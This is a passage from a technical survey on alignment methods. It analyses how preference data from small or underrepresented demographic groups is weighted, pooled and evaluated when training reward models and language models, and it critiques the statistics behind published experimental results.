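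$$L_{\text{hard}}(S) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S} L_i, \qquad L_{\text{soft}} = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

Person $i$ is on the panel with probability $\pi_i$, so the expected value of the hard objective is $\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i$. Every panel has $k$ members, so the probabilities add up to $k$, and the two expressions are equal.

With a single attribute, these chances are ordinary group weights. A group with quota share $q_g$ gets $kq_g$ seats, so if it has $np_g$ of the $n$ people in the pool, each member has a chance of $kq_g/(np_g)$, which is the importance weight $q_g/p_g$ times a constant. A group with 70 of the 1,394 people and 20% of the seats would give each member a 41% chance, compared with 9% for everyone else.

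The lottery also limits how much weight a small group can get, because no participant's chance of selection can exceed 1. PRISM's 31 Muslim participants could fill at most 31 of the 145 seats, or 21%. A panel of this size can therefore match a population, but it can't represent only a small group.

Sana and colleagues used DPO to train Llama models of three sizes. They tested the models with a "constitution" of 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had proposed and voted on for an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle, then ranked the models' answers to each question five times, with the answers in random order. The table shows how many of the other four models each model beat on average.

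| Training data | People | Comparisons | 1B model | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's own US-representative sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Everyone, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons of the 8B models, the hard panel beat the unweighted pool 61.8% of the time (95% interval 60.2–63.4%), and the soft panel beat it 52.0% of the time (50.6–53.4%). Sana and colleagues report that the advantage of panels grows with model size. This is true of the soft panel, whose lead over the unweighted pool rose from 0.04 to 0.08, but the hard panel's lead was about 0.5 at every size.

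### Why the small panel did better

The noise that weights add can't explain the soft panel's lower score. If we apply Kish's formula to people instead of comparisons, the soft panel's effective number of raters is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \pi_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2} = \frac{k^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2} \ge \frac{k^2}{\sum_i \pi_i} = k$$

because a number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square. The soft panel is therefore worth at least 145 equally weighted people, as many as the hard panel has. In the example with 70 people and a 20% quota, it would be worth about 950.

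The objective doesn't favor the hard panel either, since no model can have a lower soft-panel loss than the one that minimizes it. If training on the soft panel came close to that minimum, the hard panel's advantage must come from something this loss doesn't measure.

Repeated training is one likely explanation. Every model received 3,538 updates, enough for two passes through the full dataset. The hard panel's model had a tenth of the data, so it trained on each comparison about 20 times, while the model for the US-representative sample did so about 12 times. The ranking of the four trained models matches their number of passes, with the two that made only two passes at the bottom. All four started from base models not tuned for chat, so additional passes may have made their answers more polished regardless of whose preferences the data contained.

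Sana and colleagues noticed that training on the two small datasets had changed the models' parameters more than training on the larger ones, so they retrained those models with fewer updates to match the total change. The ranking stayed the same, and the hard panel's lead over the unweighted pool fell only from 0.53 to 0.50. But training still made 12 or 13 passes through the hard panel's data, so this check doesn't rule out repetition as the cause of the lead.

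The soft panel's weights may also have had less effect in practice than the formula implies. LEXIMIN raises the lowest chances of selection as far as the quotas allow, which tends to keep the weights even. The researchers also divided the weighted loss in each minibatch by the sum of that minibatch's weights, which cancels the weight when a batch contains only one comparison.

In the earlier half-and-half example, a minority supplies 5% of the data and its comparisons have a weight of 10. Normalizing the weights within batches of 32 comparisons, roughly the number per update in this experiment, reduces the minority's average share of the loss from 50% to 42%. With batches of four, the share falls to 16%. Training code often splits an update into batches this small to save memory. If the researchers' code normalized the weights within those batches, the soft panel's model would have stayed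 close to the unweighted one.

Other small effects could explain the soft panel's lead over the unweighted pool. Sana and colleagues describe averaging over each person's comparisons for the two panels but not for the pool, so part of the difference may come from reducing the influence of prolific raters. The judge also preferred the longer of two answers 53.7% of the time. This preference is too weak to explain the hard panel's 61.8%, but it is stronger than the soft panel's 52.0%.

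The hard panel's result may be partly luck, because the researchers drew only one such panel. They computed their intervals by resampling the judge's rankings of a fixed set of trained models, so the intervals don't measure how much the score would vary from panel to panel. They also don't report results for a random panel of 145 people. A better test would train models on several panels drawn by the lottery and several drawn at random, all for the same number of passes. If the random panels also beat the unweighted pool, demographic matching would not be the cause of the improvement.

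The panel's make-up is another reason to doubt that matching the US public caused the improvement. Most of its members were outside the United States, including 27 in the United Kingdom. Yet it beat PRISM's own US-representative sample 57.6% of the time on principles that Americans wrote.

Sana and colleagues' first version concludes that enforcing representativeness when collecting preferences works better than correcting the data afterwards. The experiment didn't compare the two, because the researchers drew both panels from existing data. The ICML 2026 version, retitled *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, has a more cautious conclusion. It also tests other weighting functions, other panel sizes and a second dataset. The hard panel still has the best result on PRISM, but the paper now calls the correction "dataset-dependent". The soft panel is more competitive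 when selecting a hard panel would discard a lot of higher-quality data.

### Copying judgments in a simulated population

DemPO's evaluation relied on a constitution and an AI judge because nobody knows which answers US adults as a whole would prefer. In a simulation, the researcher can set the population's preferences and check directly whether weighting recovers them. Stephanie Eckman, Bolei Ma and colleagues ran such a simulation in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*. PAIR, or population-aligned instance replication, copies the judgments of underrepresented annotators until each group has its target share.

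The researchers started with 3,000 tweets and used 12 people's judgments of whether each one was offensive. If a share $p$ of those people called a tweet offensive, the simulated population had two equally common types of people, who would call it offensive with probabilities

$$p_A = \max(p - \beta, 0), \qquad p_B = \min(p + \beta, 1)$$

Here $\beta$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.3, so the two types usually differed by 10 to 60 percentage points. Even a 10-point gap is twice the typical gap between broad demographic groups on everyday prompts. The researchers then simulated four sets of judgments. The last column of the table shows the expected error in the share calling a tweet offensive, for tweets where neither probability reaches 0 or 1.

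| Dataset | Type A judgments per tweet | Type B judgments per tweet | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 | $-\beta/3$ |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 | $-\beta/2$ |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each included twice | 0 |

In the smaller unbalanced dataset, type B supplies a third of the judgments but makes up half of the population, so its weight is 1.5, compared with 0.75 for type A. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 2 and 1, so PAIR includes each type B judgment twice. The method rounds weights that aren't whole numbers, which would be unnecessary with a weighted loss.

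Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on each dataset with five random seeds. They measured calibration as the average difference between the predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of the original 12 annotators who had called it offensive. Models trained on the unbalanced data became less well calibrated as $\beta$ increased, as we would expect from the last column of the table. Models trained on the adjusted data were about as well calibrated as those trained on the representative data at every value of $\beta$.

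The adjustment barely changed the F1 score, which measures how well the model labels tweets as offensive or not. A bias of a few points changes a yes-or-no label only when opinion is almost evenly divided. Similarly, such a bias rarely changes which response a reward model ranks higher.

Results for hate speech were unstable. Annotators had applied that label in only 16.7% of cases, and the simulation distorts rare labels. If none of the original annotators called a tweet hateful and $\beta$ is 0.2, type B people call it hateful 20% of the time, while the rate for type A people stays at 0% because it can't go lower. The simulated population's rate is then 10%, but calibration is still measured against 0%. The unbalanced datasets have expected rates of 5% and 6.7%, which are closer to 0% because these datasets underrepresent type B.

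This may explain why the unbalanced data gave better calibration than the representative data when $\beta$ was between 0.10 and 0.20. It doesn't explain why the adjusted data also gave better calibration than the representative data, since those two datasets have the same expected rates. Chance probably contributed, because the researchers simulated each dataset only once for each value of $\beta$. Among tweets that 40% to 60% of the annotators had labeled hateful, where probabilities never reach 0 or 1, the adjusted data performed about as well as the representative data and better than the unbalanced data.

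PAIR worked under favorable conditions. The underrepresented type already supplied a third of the judgments and needed only double weight, so the nine judgments per tweet kept an effective sample size of eight. A group that supplies 5% of the data would need far more copies of each judgment. In the simulation, the recorded type also accounted for all systematic disagreement. Because at least nine people judged every tweet, the network could not memorize everyone's answers, as it might with PRISM.

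### Weights from a global reward model

Oh and colleagues, who fitted reward models to individual countries, used weights that don't depend on population shares. The weights reduce the influence of choices that contradict an existing "global" reward model. The full method, first called Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization (MCPO), also filters the data. If $r_0$ is the global model's reward and $T$ is a temperature setting, the weight is

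$$w = \min\left(e^{(r_0(x,y_w) - r_0(x,y_l))/T},\ 1\right)$$

A choice has a weight of 1 if the global model scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one. If the global model scores the rejected response higher by 1.4 and $T = 1$, the weight is 0.25.

To see what these weights do to the learned reward, suppose a share $s$ of a country's people prefer the first of two responses, and the global model scores it $d$ points above the second. With many judgments of the pair and a flexible model, the weighted loss is smallest when the learned reward gap is

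$$\log\frac{s}{1-s} + \frac{d}{T}$$

The first term is the country's own reward gap, and the weights add the global model's gap to it. If 60% of a country's people prefer the second response, the first term is −0.41. If the global model favors the first response by 1 point and $T = 1$, the trained model will favor the first response by 0.59, even though most people in the country prefer the second. The weights therefore move the country's reward toward the global one. This can reduce noise when a country has little data, but it also suppresses the country's preferences where they differ from the global model's.

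The filter works in the opposite direction and, in its basic form, removes every comparison in which the annotator agreed with the global model. This leaves about 41% of the data for OpenAssistant, the smaller of the two reward models tested. Training on the remaining data without weights gave an average accuracy of 46.9% on new comparisons, worse than guessing, because the model had learned mainly to reverse the global model's choices. Combining the filter with the weights raised accuracy to 62.7%, compared with 62.1% for plain training on all of the country's data.

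The next table shows percent accuracy by country. The ranges come from three runs that shuffled the training data differently.

| Country | Plain training | Filtered and weighted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 60.03 ± 0.14 | 61.11 ± 0.69 | +1.08 |
| South Africa | 61.80 ± 0.31 | 60.38 ± 1.25 | −1.42 |
| New Zealand | 62.58 ± 1.37 | 61.93 ± 0.61 | −0.65 |
| Australia | 59.93 ± 0.80 | 59.20 ± 0.08 | −0.73 |
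| Mexico | 60.93 ± 1.52 | 67.65 ± 1.76 | +6.72 |
| Israel | 65.96 ± 1.12 | 64.32 ± 0.51 | −1.64 |
| Canada | 63.58 ± 0.93 | 64.45 ± 0.44 | +0.87 |
| Average | 62.12 | 62.72 | +0.60 |

If the ranges are standard deviations, the average difference of 0.60 points has a standard error of about 0.3 from shuffling alone. The larger problem is that the gain comes from Mexico, while plain training was better by an average of 0.4 points across the other six countries.

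The accuracies for Mexico in the tests of different settings are all multiples of 1/122, which suggests a test set of 122 comparisons. The method's improvement for Mexico would then be about eight comparisons. PRISM participants supplied about 41 comparisons each in DemPO's version of the data, so Mexico's test set may represent only about three people. The reported ranges don't include the uncertainty from testing on so few people, because every run used the same test set.

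An anonymous draft, *Multi-Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, already contained these averages. Oh and colleagues presented the final version, with "Multi-Cultural" changed to "Steerable" in the title, at the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop at ICML 2026. At least three reviewers assessed each paper, but the workshop welcomes work in progress and treats accepted papers as non-archival (Pluralistic Alignment Workshop, 2026).

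The workshop version reports an average of 63.4% after tuning the filter and the temperature. It describes only training and test sets, so the researchers seem to have chosen these settings by their test accuracy, which would make the figure too optimistic. In a separate test of filter settings, the average was 61.0% at what appears to be the setting that gave 62.7% in the main results. That 1.7-point difference is nearly three times the reported gain over plain training.

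A new control experiment provides better evidence that the filter helps. Weighted training on the 58% of comparisons that the global model agreed with least gave an average accuracy of 63.7%, compared with 60.3% for a random 58% with the same kind of weights. The choice of comparisons therefore seems to matter, although this filter setting was the best of nine.

The method helped less with Tülu 3, a larger reward model with 8 billion parameters. The model's accuracy was 62.6% before any training on the country's data and 62.9% after plain training. Accuracy was 63.0% with weights alone, and adding the filter lowered it to 61.4%.

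Oh and colleagues also compared OpenAssistant's scores with real survey answers from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international opinion polls. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average match was 83.0 for the global model and 89.7 for their method. They tested only four countries, leaving out two where plain training had done better on PRISM. They also report no survey result for plain training, so the improvement could come from training on a country's data rather than from their particular method.

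### More weight for the group with the highest loss

A developer can also let the weights change during training, according to how well the model fits each group. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimize the loss of the worst-fitted group:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta\ \max_{\alpha}\ \sum_g \alpha_g L_g(\theta)$$

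where $L_g$ is the average loss on group $g$, and the weights $\alpha_g$ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The two sides are equal because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. MaxMin-RLHF pursues a similar aim with a separate reward model for each group.

Putting all the weight on one group at each step would make training unstable, so the algorithm shifts the weights gradually. It starts with a weight for every group and repeats four steps:

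1. Draw a comparison at random from the data, and note its group $g$ and its loss $\ell$.
2. Multiply $\alpha_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell/p_g}$, where $p_g$ is the group's share of the data and $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model with the gradient of $\ell$, multiplied by $\alpha_g/p_g$ and a learning rate.

The factor in the last step is an importance weight with $\alpha_g$ as the group's target share. The algorithm therefore does ordinary group weighting with a target that moves toward the group with the highest loss. In the second step, a group with a small data share comes up rarely, but each of its comparisons changes its weight more. So before rescaling, the logarithm of each group's weight grows by $\eta L_g$ per step on average, whatever the group's size.

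Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's name or description to the prompt, so the model can learn different preferences for different groups. They prove that for convex losses, such as DPO's when the developer trains only the last layer, the error in the worst group's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. The proof applies to the parameters averaged over training, not to their final values.

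The researchers first tested the method on 300 simulated comparisons from two groups, with 20 random seeds. They compared it with unweighted training and fixed weights inversely proportional to group size. The method gave the lowest worst-group loss when the groups differed in size, in preferences or in both. Its advantage over fixed weights was small when only size differed, because fixed weights already correct that imbalance. When the groups were equal in size, fixed weights had no effect.

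They then trained Gemma-2B, a small language model, on GlobalOpinionQA questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The preferred response was the country's most common answer, and the rejected one was a random other option. For this test they used a squared loss instead of DPO's logistic one. Over five seeds, the method improved the worst group's loss and accuracy compared with unweighted training, and it narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups. They did not include fixed group weights in this comparison.

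The algorithm increased the weights of the second and fifth groups and reduced the other three. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, these two are Egypt, with 570 questions, and Japan, with 712, the most of the five. China has the fewest, 309, and its weight fell. A small group gains weight under this method only if the model also fits it badly. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the method has little advantage when groups are equal in size and equally hard to learn.

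### When a group's loss is high because of noise

A group's loss can be high because the model has learned the wrong preferences or because the group's choices are hard to predict. Suppose members of group A choose the first response 95% of the time and members of group B choose it 60% of the time, and the model already predicts both rates exactly. No model can do better, but the average loss is 0.20 for group A and 0.67 for group B. The algorithm still raises group B's weight at every step. If the groups start with equal weights and $\eta$ is 0.01, their expected growth rates imply the following shares.

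| Steps | Group B's share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 62% |
| 500 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Group B gains nothing from the added weight, because the model already fits it as well as possible. Group A loses nearly all its influence on later updates, so the model may become worse for its members. Careless labels have the same effect, since they raise a group's loss and therefore its weight. A large network trained for many passes can eventually lower group B's training loss, but only by memorizing individual choices that don't generalize.

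The experiment with survey questions couldn't reveal this problem because it treated each country's most common answer as the preferred one, even if only a slight majority had chosen it. This removed the disagreement within each country that would keep the loss high in real preference data.

The weights are also noisier for small groups. If the model ranks a comparison wrongly by a reward gap of 2, the loss is 2.13. Before rescaling, this comparison multiplies the group's weight by 1.04 if the group supplies half the data, but by 1.53 if it supplies 5%. A few careless answers can therefore shift the model's training toward a small group, and an unusual run of easy comparisons can shift it away.

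Ramesh and colleagues suggest a setting that trades worst-group performance for average performance. This limits the damage but doesn't distinguish whether a group's high loss comes from noise or a poor fit. A developer could instead base the weights on how far each group's loss is above the lowest loss any model could achieve for it. Estimating that minimum requires several members of the group to judge the same pairs, to show how often they disagree. With a few hundred comparisons from a few dozen people, the estimate could easily be too rough to show whether the group needs more weight.

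## When a small group's reward is too noisy to trust

A few hundred comparisons from a few dozen people may be too few to learn a group's reward, however the developer weights them. Before training, the developer can get a first warning by checking the number of comparisons against the number of coefficients to be learned. After training, the developer can test the reward on members of the group whose judgments were left out of training.

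### How the error depends on the group's data

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, bounded the error of a Bradley-Terry reward that is linear in fixed features, as it is when the developer trains only the last layer. Let $v_i$ be the difference between the features of the two responses in comparison $i$, and let $d$ be the number of coefficients. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

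$$\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \le C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n v_i v_i^\top$$

Here $\hat\theta$ contains the estimated coefficients and $\theta^*$ the true ones, $B$ is an assumed limit on their size, and $C$ is a constant. Apart from the small term $\lambda I$, the left side is the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the compared pairs. The factor $\gamma$ is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the largest possible reward gap grows, because near-certain choices reveal little about the size of a gap.

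For a reward fitted to one group, $n$ counts only that group's comparisons, so the error falls with the square root of that number.

Zhu and colleagues don't give a value for $C$, so a developer can't use the bound to estimate the size of the error. The usual large-sample approximation for logistic regression gives a typical error in a reward gap of about $2\sqrt{d/n}$ when choices split nearly evenly.

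| Coefficients | Typical error with 500 comparisons | Comparisons needed for an error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 10,000 |
| 4,096 | No usable estimate | About 410,000 |

The usual gap of 5 percentage points between broad groups corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.2. To keep the error that small, a developer needs roughly 100 independent comparisons per coefficient, and more if the same people made many of the comparisons. The last row is too pessimistic for most real models, because a penalty on large coefficients leaves many of them with little effect.

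The error can also be much larger for some kinds of response than for others. Suppose that in 490 of a group's 500 comparisons the responses differ only in length, and in the other 10 they differ only in formality. If each difference is one unit, the standard error is 0.09 for the estimated effect of length and 0.63 for that of formality. If no comparison involved formality, the data would contain no information about it, and the bound would be no tighter than what the assumed limit $B$ already implies. A developer should count the group's comparisons for each feature that matters to the group, as well as in total.

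### One reward per group

MaxMin-RLHF depends heavily on such estimates. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward $r_g$ for each group and then train one language model $\pi$ to make the lowest group's average reward as high as possible:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_g\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_g(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term is the usual KL penalty, with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as the reference model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the language model to increase that group's reward. If the groups are unknown, it starts with several reward models, assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts that person's choices, refits the models, and repeats.

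Comparisons identify only differences in reward, so the developer has to choose a common zero point before determining which group's reward is lowest. One option is to measure each group's reward relative to that group's average reward for the reference model's responses.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method by using GPT-4 to simulate users from two groups with different tastes. They first measured how well a single reward model predicted the minority's choices. Its accuracy fell from 70.4% when the groups were equal in size to 48.8% when the majority was twice as large and 42.0% when it was ten times as large.

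The MaxMin-RLHF paper then compares language models on 50 prompts. On three datasets, MaxMin-RLHF's win rates against the starting model, judged by the second group's preferences, were 60.0%, 56.0% and 55.6%. Training with a single reward on data with a 10:1 group imbalance gave 45.1%, 46.0% and 45.0%. However, MaxMin-RLHF's reward models appear to have been trained on equal numbers of users from each group, so this comparison doesn't show how the method performs when one group is small. Its advantage over a single reward trained on equal groups averaged only about 4 percentage points, and a win rate measured on 50 prompts has a standard error of about 7 points.

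Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz repeated the small-scale version of the experiment for *SharedRep-RLHF*, using IMDb film reviews. The majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred short ones. MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrank, and the minority's scores approached the majority's only when that share reached about 20%.

The researchers also tried two tasks with other preferences. The table shows the minority's average score under MaxMin-RLHF. The last row comes from a language model trained on the groups' true rewards.

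| Minority's share of the data | Film reviews | Math explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.239 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.137 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.194 |
| 15% | – | 0.317 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.296 |
| True rewards | 0.808 | 0.415 |

On film reviews, raising the share from 1% to 20% closed less than two fifths of the gap to the true rewards. On math explanations, the score fell by 0.1 when the share rose from 1% to 5%. The reported uncertainties of 0.002 to 0.004 are far too small to explain that drop, so they probably leave out differences between training runs.

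The 20% figure isn't a general threshold, because the error depends on how many comparisons the minority supplies. If each of the 25,000 reviews in IMDb's training set yielded one comparison, a 20% share would be 5,000 comparisons. The same share of a 1,000-comparison dataset would be 200, while 1% of a million would be 10,000. The simulated minority always chose the response with the higher score. Real people are less consistent, so a real group would probably need more comparisons.

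### How precise a held-out test is

A developer can check a group's reward by measuring how often it agrees with the choices of people left out of training. Suppose it agrees with 62% of 200 held-out choices. If the choices are independent, the 95% interval is

$$0.62 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.62\times0.38}{200}} = 0.62\pm0.067$$

or about 55% to 69%. An interval of 2 points either way would take about 2,260 choices. If 10 people made 20 choices each, and the model's successes on the same person's choices have a correlation of 0.1, the design effect widens the interval to 11.5 points either way. The model might then be barely better than a coin toss.

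The developer mainly needs to know whether the group's model beats the pooled model, trained on everyone's data. Testing both on the same pairs makes this comparison more precise, because pairs on which they agree cancel out. If only the group model is right on $b$ of the $n$ pairs, and only the pooled model is right on $c$, the difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

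Suppose the pooled model gets 58% of the 200 pairs right, with $b=24$ and $c=16$. The group model's gain is 4 points, with an interval of ±6.2 points.

This formula still treats pairs as independent. To allow for repeated judgments by the same people, the developer can resample annotators:

1. Draw as many annotators as the test set contains, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
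2. Take all the pairs judged by each annotator drawn, counting them again each time that person appears.
3. Calculate the difference in accuracy between the two models.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Now suppose the group model gets 8 more pairs right than the pooled model for one of the 10 people. For the others, the differences are 4, 3, 1, 0, 0, −1, −2, −2 and −3. The group model's total lead is still 8 pairs out of 200, or 4 percentage points.

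| Method | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Treating all 200 pairs as independent | −2 to 10 |
| Resampling the 10 annotators | −5 to 15 |
| $t$-interval from the 10 people's differences | −8 to 16 |

Without the first person, the gain is exactly zero. Resampling shows how much the gain depends on that person, but with only 10 people its interval is still too narrow, so the $t$-interval is safer. None of these methods accounts for the noise from training. To measure that noise, the developer has to retrain both models several times, ideally on resampled sets of training annotators.

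### Gains for seven countries

Recent experiments on real groups have produced gains about the size of these intervals. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the two reward models tested by Oh and colleagues gained or lost on held-out PRISM participants after fine-tuning on each country's data, without weights or filters. The test-set sizes are inferred from the reported percentages. The interval assumes that the pairs are independent and that fine-tuning changes the model's choice on a fifth of them.

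| Country | Test pairs | Change with OpenAssistant | Change with Tülu 3 | Interval, either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 462 | +5.5 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| South Africa | 281 | −2.3 | −1.9 | 5.2 |
| New Zealand | 359 | +6.0 | +4.1 | 4.6 |
| Australia | 411 | +0.3 | −1.1 | 4.3 |
| Mexico | 122 | +9.3 | +0.6 | 7.9 |
| Israel | 284 | +2.9 | −0.1 | 5.2 |
| Canada | 346 | +3.2 | +0.8 | 4.7 |
| Average | – | +3.6 | +0.3 | – |

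With OpenAssistant, the gains for Chile, New Zealand and Mexico exceed their intervals. But each person probably supplied about 40 pairs. If pairs from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, the intervals would more than double, and no country's gain would exceed its interval.

The average gain for OpenAssistant is better supported. If we treat the seven countries as a sample, its interval runs from about 0 to 7 points. Some of that gain may have come from adapting to PRISM's conversations in general, since the researchers did not compare these models with one tuned on all countries' PRISM data.

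A shared model doesn't always serve small groups worse. *P-GenRM* (2026), a paper on a personalized reward model, sorted PRISM's users by preference rather than demographics, into groups with 18 to 930 samples each. The model's accuracy was 65.32% over all samples and 65.21% when every group counted equally. That average can still hide low accuracy in some groups, and an accuracy measured on 18 samples has a confidence interval of about 22 points either way.

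### Why optimization makes the errors worse

A reward model's errors can do more harm than their average size suggests, because training a language model against the reward selects responses that the reward model overrates. Suppose a language model writes 16 responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest estimated reward. Let the true rewards and the estimation errors be independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the chosen response appears 2.5 points better than a typical one but is only 1.25 points better. With a quarter as much data, the errors are about twice as large, and the chosen response appears 3.9 points better but is only 0.8 points better.

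In this example, choosing from more responses still raises the true reward, but in practice it can fall, because optimization moves the language model toward unusual responses, for which the estimates are worst. Suppose one response appears in only a single comparison and wins it by luck. The fitted model will give that response the highest reward it can, and a language model trained to maximize that reward will keep producing it. More comparisons of other responses won't correct this. Zhu and colleagues proved that even with only four possible responses, choosing the one with the highest estimated reward can lose at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large the dataset.

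In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever the model's size. More data reduced the harm from optimizing too far against the reward model. The threshold probably depends on the pretrained model and the task, so it isn't a minimum for today's models.

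Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far a given amount of data allows the language model to move. They assume that the true rewards of possible responses are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and that each response has a probability $p$ of being relevant to a given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ from the reference model, no method can gain more than

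$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Once $K$ passes the logarithm, moving further can't raise this limit. If $p$ is 0.01, that happens at a $K$ of 2.4 with 500 comparisons and 5.3 with 10,000, which correspond to choosing the best of about 30 responses and the best of about 540. The gain is then limited to 2.2$\sigma$ and 3.3$\sigma$ respectively, so a small group's data might still support a useful change if the developer stops early. But $p$ is hard to know, and a real reward model may start to do harm sooner.

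The researchers tested the formula with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. The best achievable gain rose roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when a third of the labels were wrong. A $\log M$ fit was nearly as good, and under either fit the gain grows slowly with the amount of data.

Pessimistic estimation is a more direct remedy. Zhu and colleagues consider every set of coefficients within the confidence bound and judge a language model by the lowest reward that any of them gives it. If $\bar\phi_\pi$ is the average feature vector of the model's responses, $v$ is a reference vector such as the most common one in the data, and $f$ is the width of the bound, the pessimistic value is

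$$(\bar\phi_\pi-v)^\top\hat\theta\;-\;f\,\big\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\rVert$$

The second term is large for responses unlike those the group compared. In the earlier example, suppose the estimated benefit is 0.5 for a longer response and 0.9 for a formal one. Ordinary training would favor formality, but pessimistic training would favor length, because the lower ends of the 95% intervals are about 0.3 for length and −0.3 for formality.

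Developers can't calculate this penalty exactly for a whole neural network. They can use a KL penalty, which is a cruder substitute, or train several reward models on resampled annotators to see where the estimates differ. Using either method to limit optimization keeps the language model close to its reference model, which may already reflect the majority's preferences.

### Choosing between the group model and the pooled model

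These checks lead to a simple procedure:

1. Before training, set aside some of the group's annotators with all their comparisons, and decide how large a gain would be worth having.
2. Train a pooled model and a group model on the remaining data, with the same settings and several random seeds.
3. Compare their accuracy on the held-out annotators, and calculate the interval for the difference by annotator.
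4. Use the group model only if the gain exceeds its interval and is large enough to matter. Otherwise, keep the pooled model.
5. If the group model passes, limit how far the language model moves, then ask new members of the group to compare its responses with those of a model trained on the pooled reward.

The last step is necessary because agreement on old pairs doesn't show how the reward will behave under optimization. With few annotators, the developer can use cross-fitting with the data split by annotator instead of by prompt. This uses everyone's judgments for testing, but the results from different folds aren't fully independent.

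*When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) proposes a similar test for personalized models in general. The practitioner chooses a minimum gain and tests whether every group achieves it. Splitting people by several attributes soon leaves too little data for the test. With 1,000 test examples and five yes-or-no attributes, each combination has about 31 examples.

The procedure's default arguably favors the majority, which supplies most of the pooled data. *PAFO* (2026), a method for personalized reward models, treats a model trained on mixed data as majority-oriented for this reason and fine-tunes it on each minority's data. The group's small sample gives it little influence on the pooled model and also makes it hard to show that the group needs a different one.

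The main reply is that a noisy group model harms the group's own members, and the test uses their choices to measure which model suits them better. The test can also detect severe neglect with few people. In the simulation by Chakraborty and colleagues, accuracy for the minority was 28 points lower with a 10:1 imbalance than with equal groups. Even the 10-person test above, with its ±12-point interval, would probably detect a difference that large.

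The reply is weaker when the group is only moderately neglected. If people vary as much as they did in that test, using all 31 of PRISM's Muslim participants would give an interval of about 6 points either way. Reliably detecting a 3-point gain would require about 250 people. The group could therefore be left with a slightly worse model indefinitely just because it is small.

A failed test therefore doesn't prove that the pooled model suits the group. An interval from −2 to 10 points is a reason to recruit more annotators. The strict rule makes sense where broad groups usually differ little, especially since optimization magnifies errors. If the group's defining trait is directly relevant to the task, as religion is for a chatbot that gives advice about fasting, a large difference is more plausible and the developer could accept weaker evidence.

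## Borrowing information from other groups

A developer can train a model on everyone's comparisons and use the group's own data only to estimate how the group differs. This is a middle option between a noisy model of one group and a pooled model of everyone. If the differences are small or of only a few kinds, a few hundred comparisons from the group may be enough to estimate them.

### Partial pooling

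For a single pair of responses, the group's judgments give an estimate of its log-odds of preferring the first response, with sampling variance $v$. The pooled data give a precise estimate for people in general. Suppose the true log-odds of different groups vary around the general figure with standard deviation $\tau$. If the developer gives the group's own estimate a weight $\omega$ and the pooled estimate a weight $1-\omega$, the expected squared error is

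$$\omega^2 v + (1-\omega)^2\tau^2$$

The first term is noise and the second is bias. The sum is smallest at

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + v}$$

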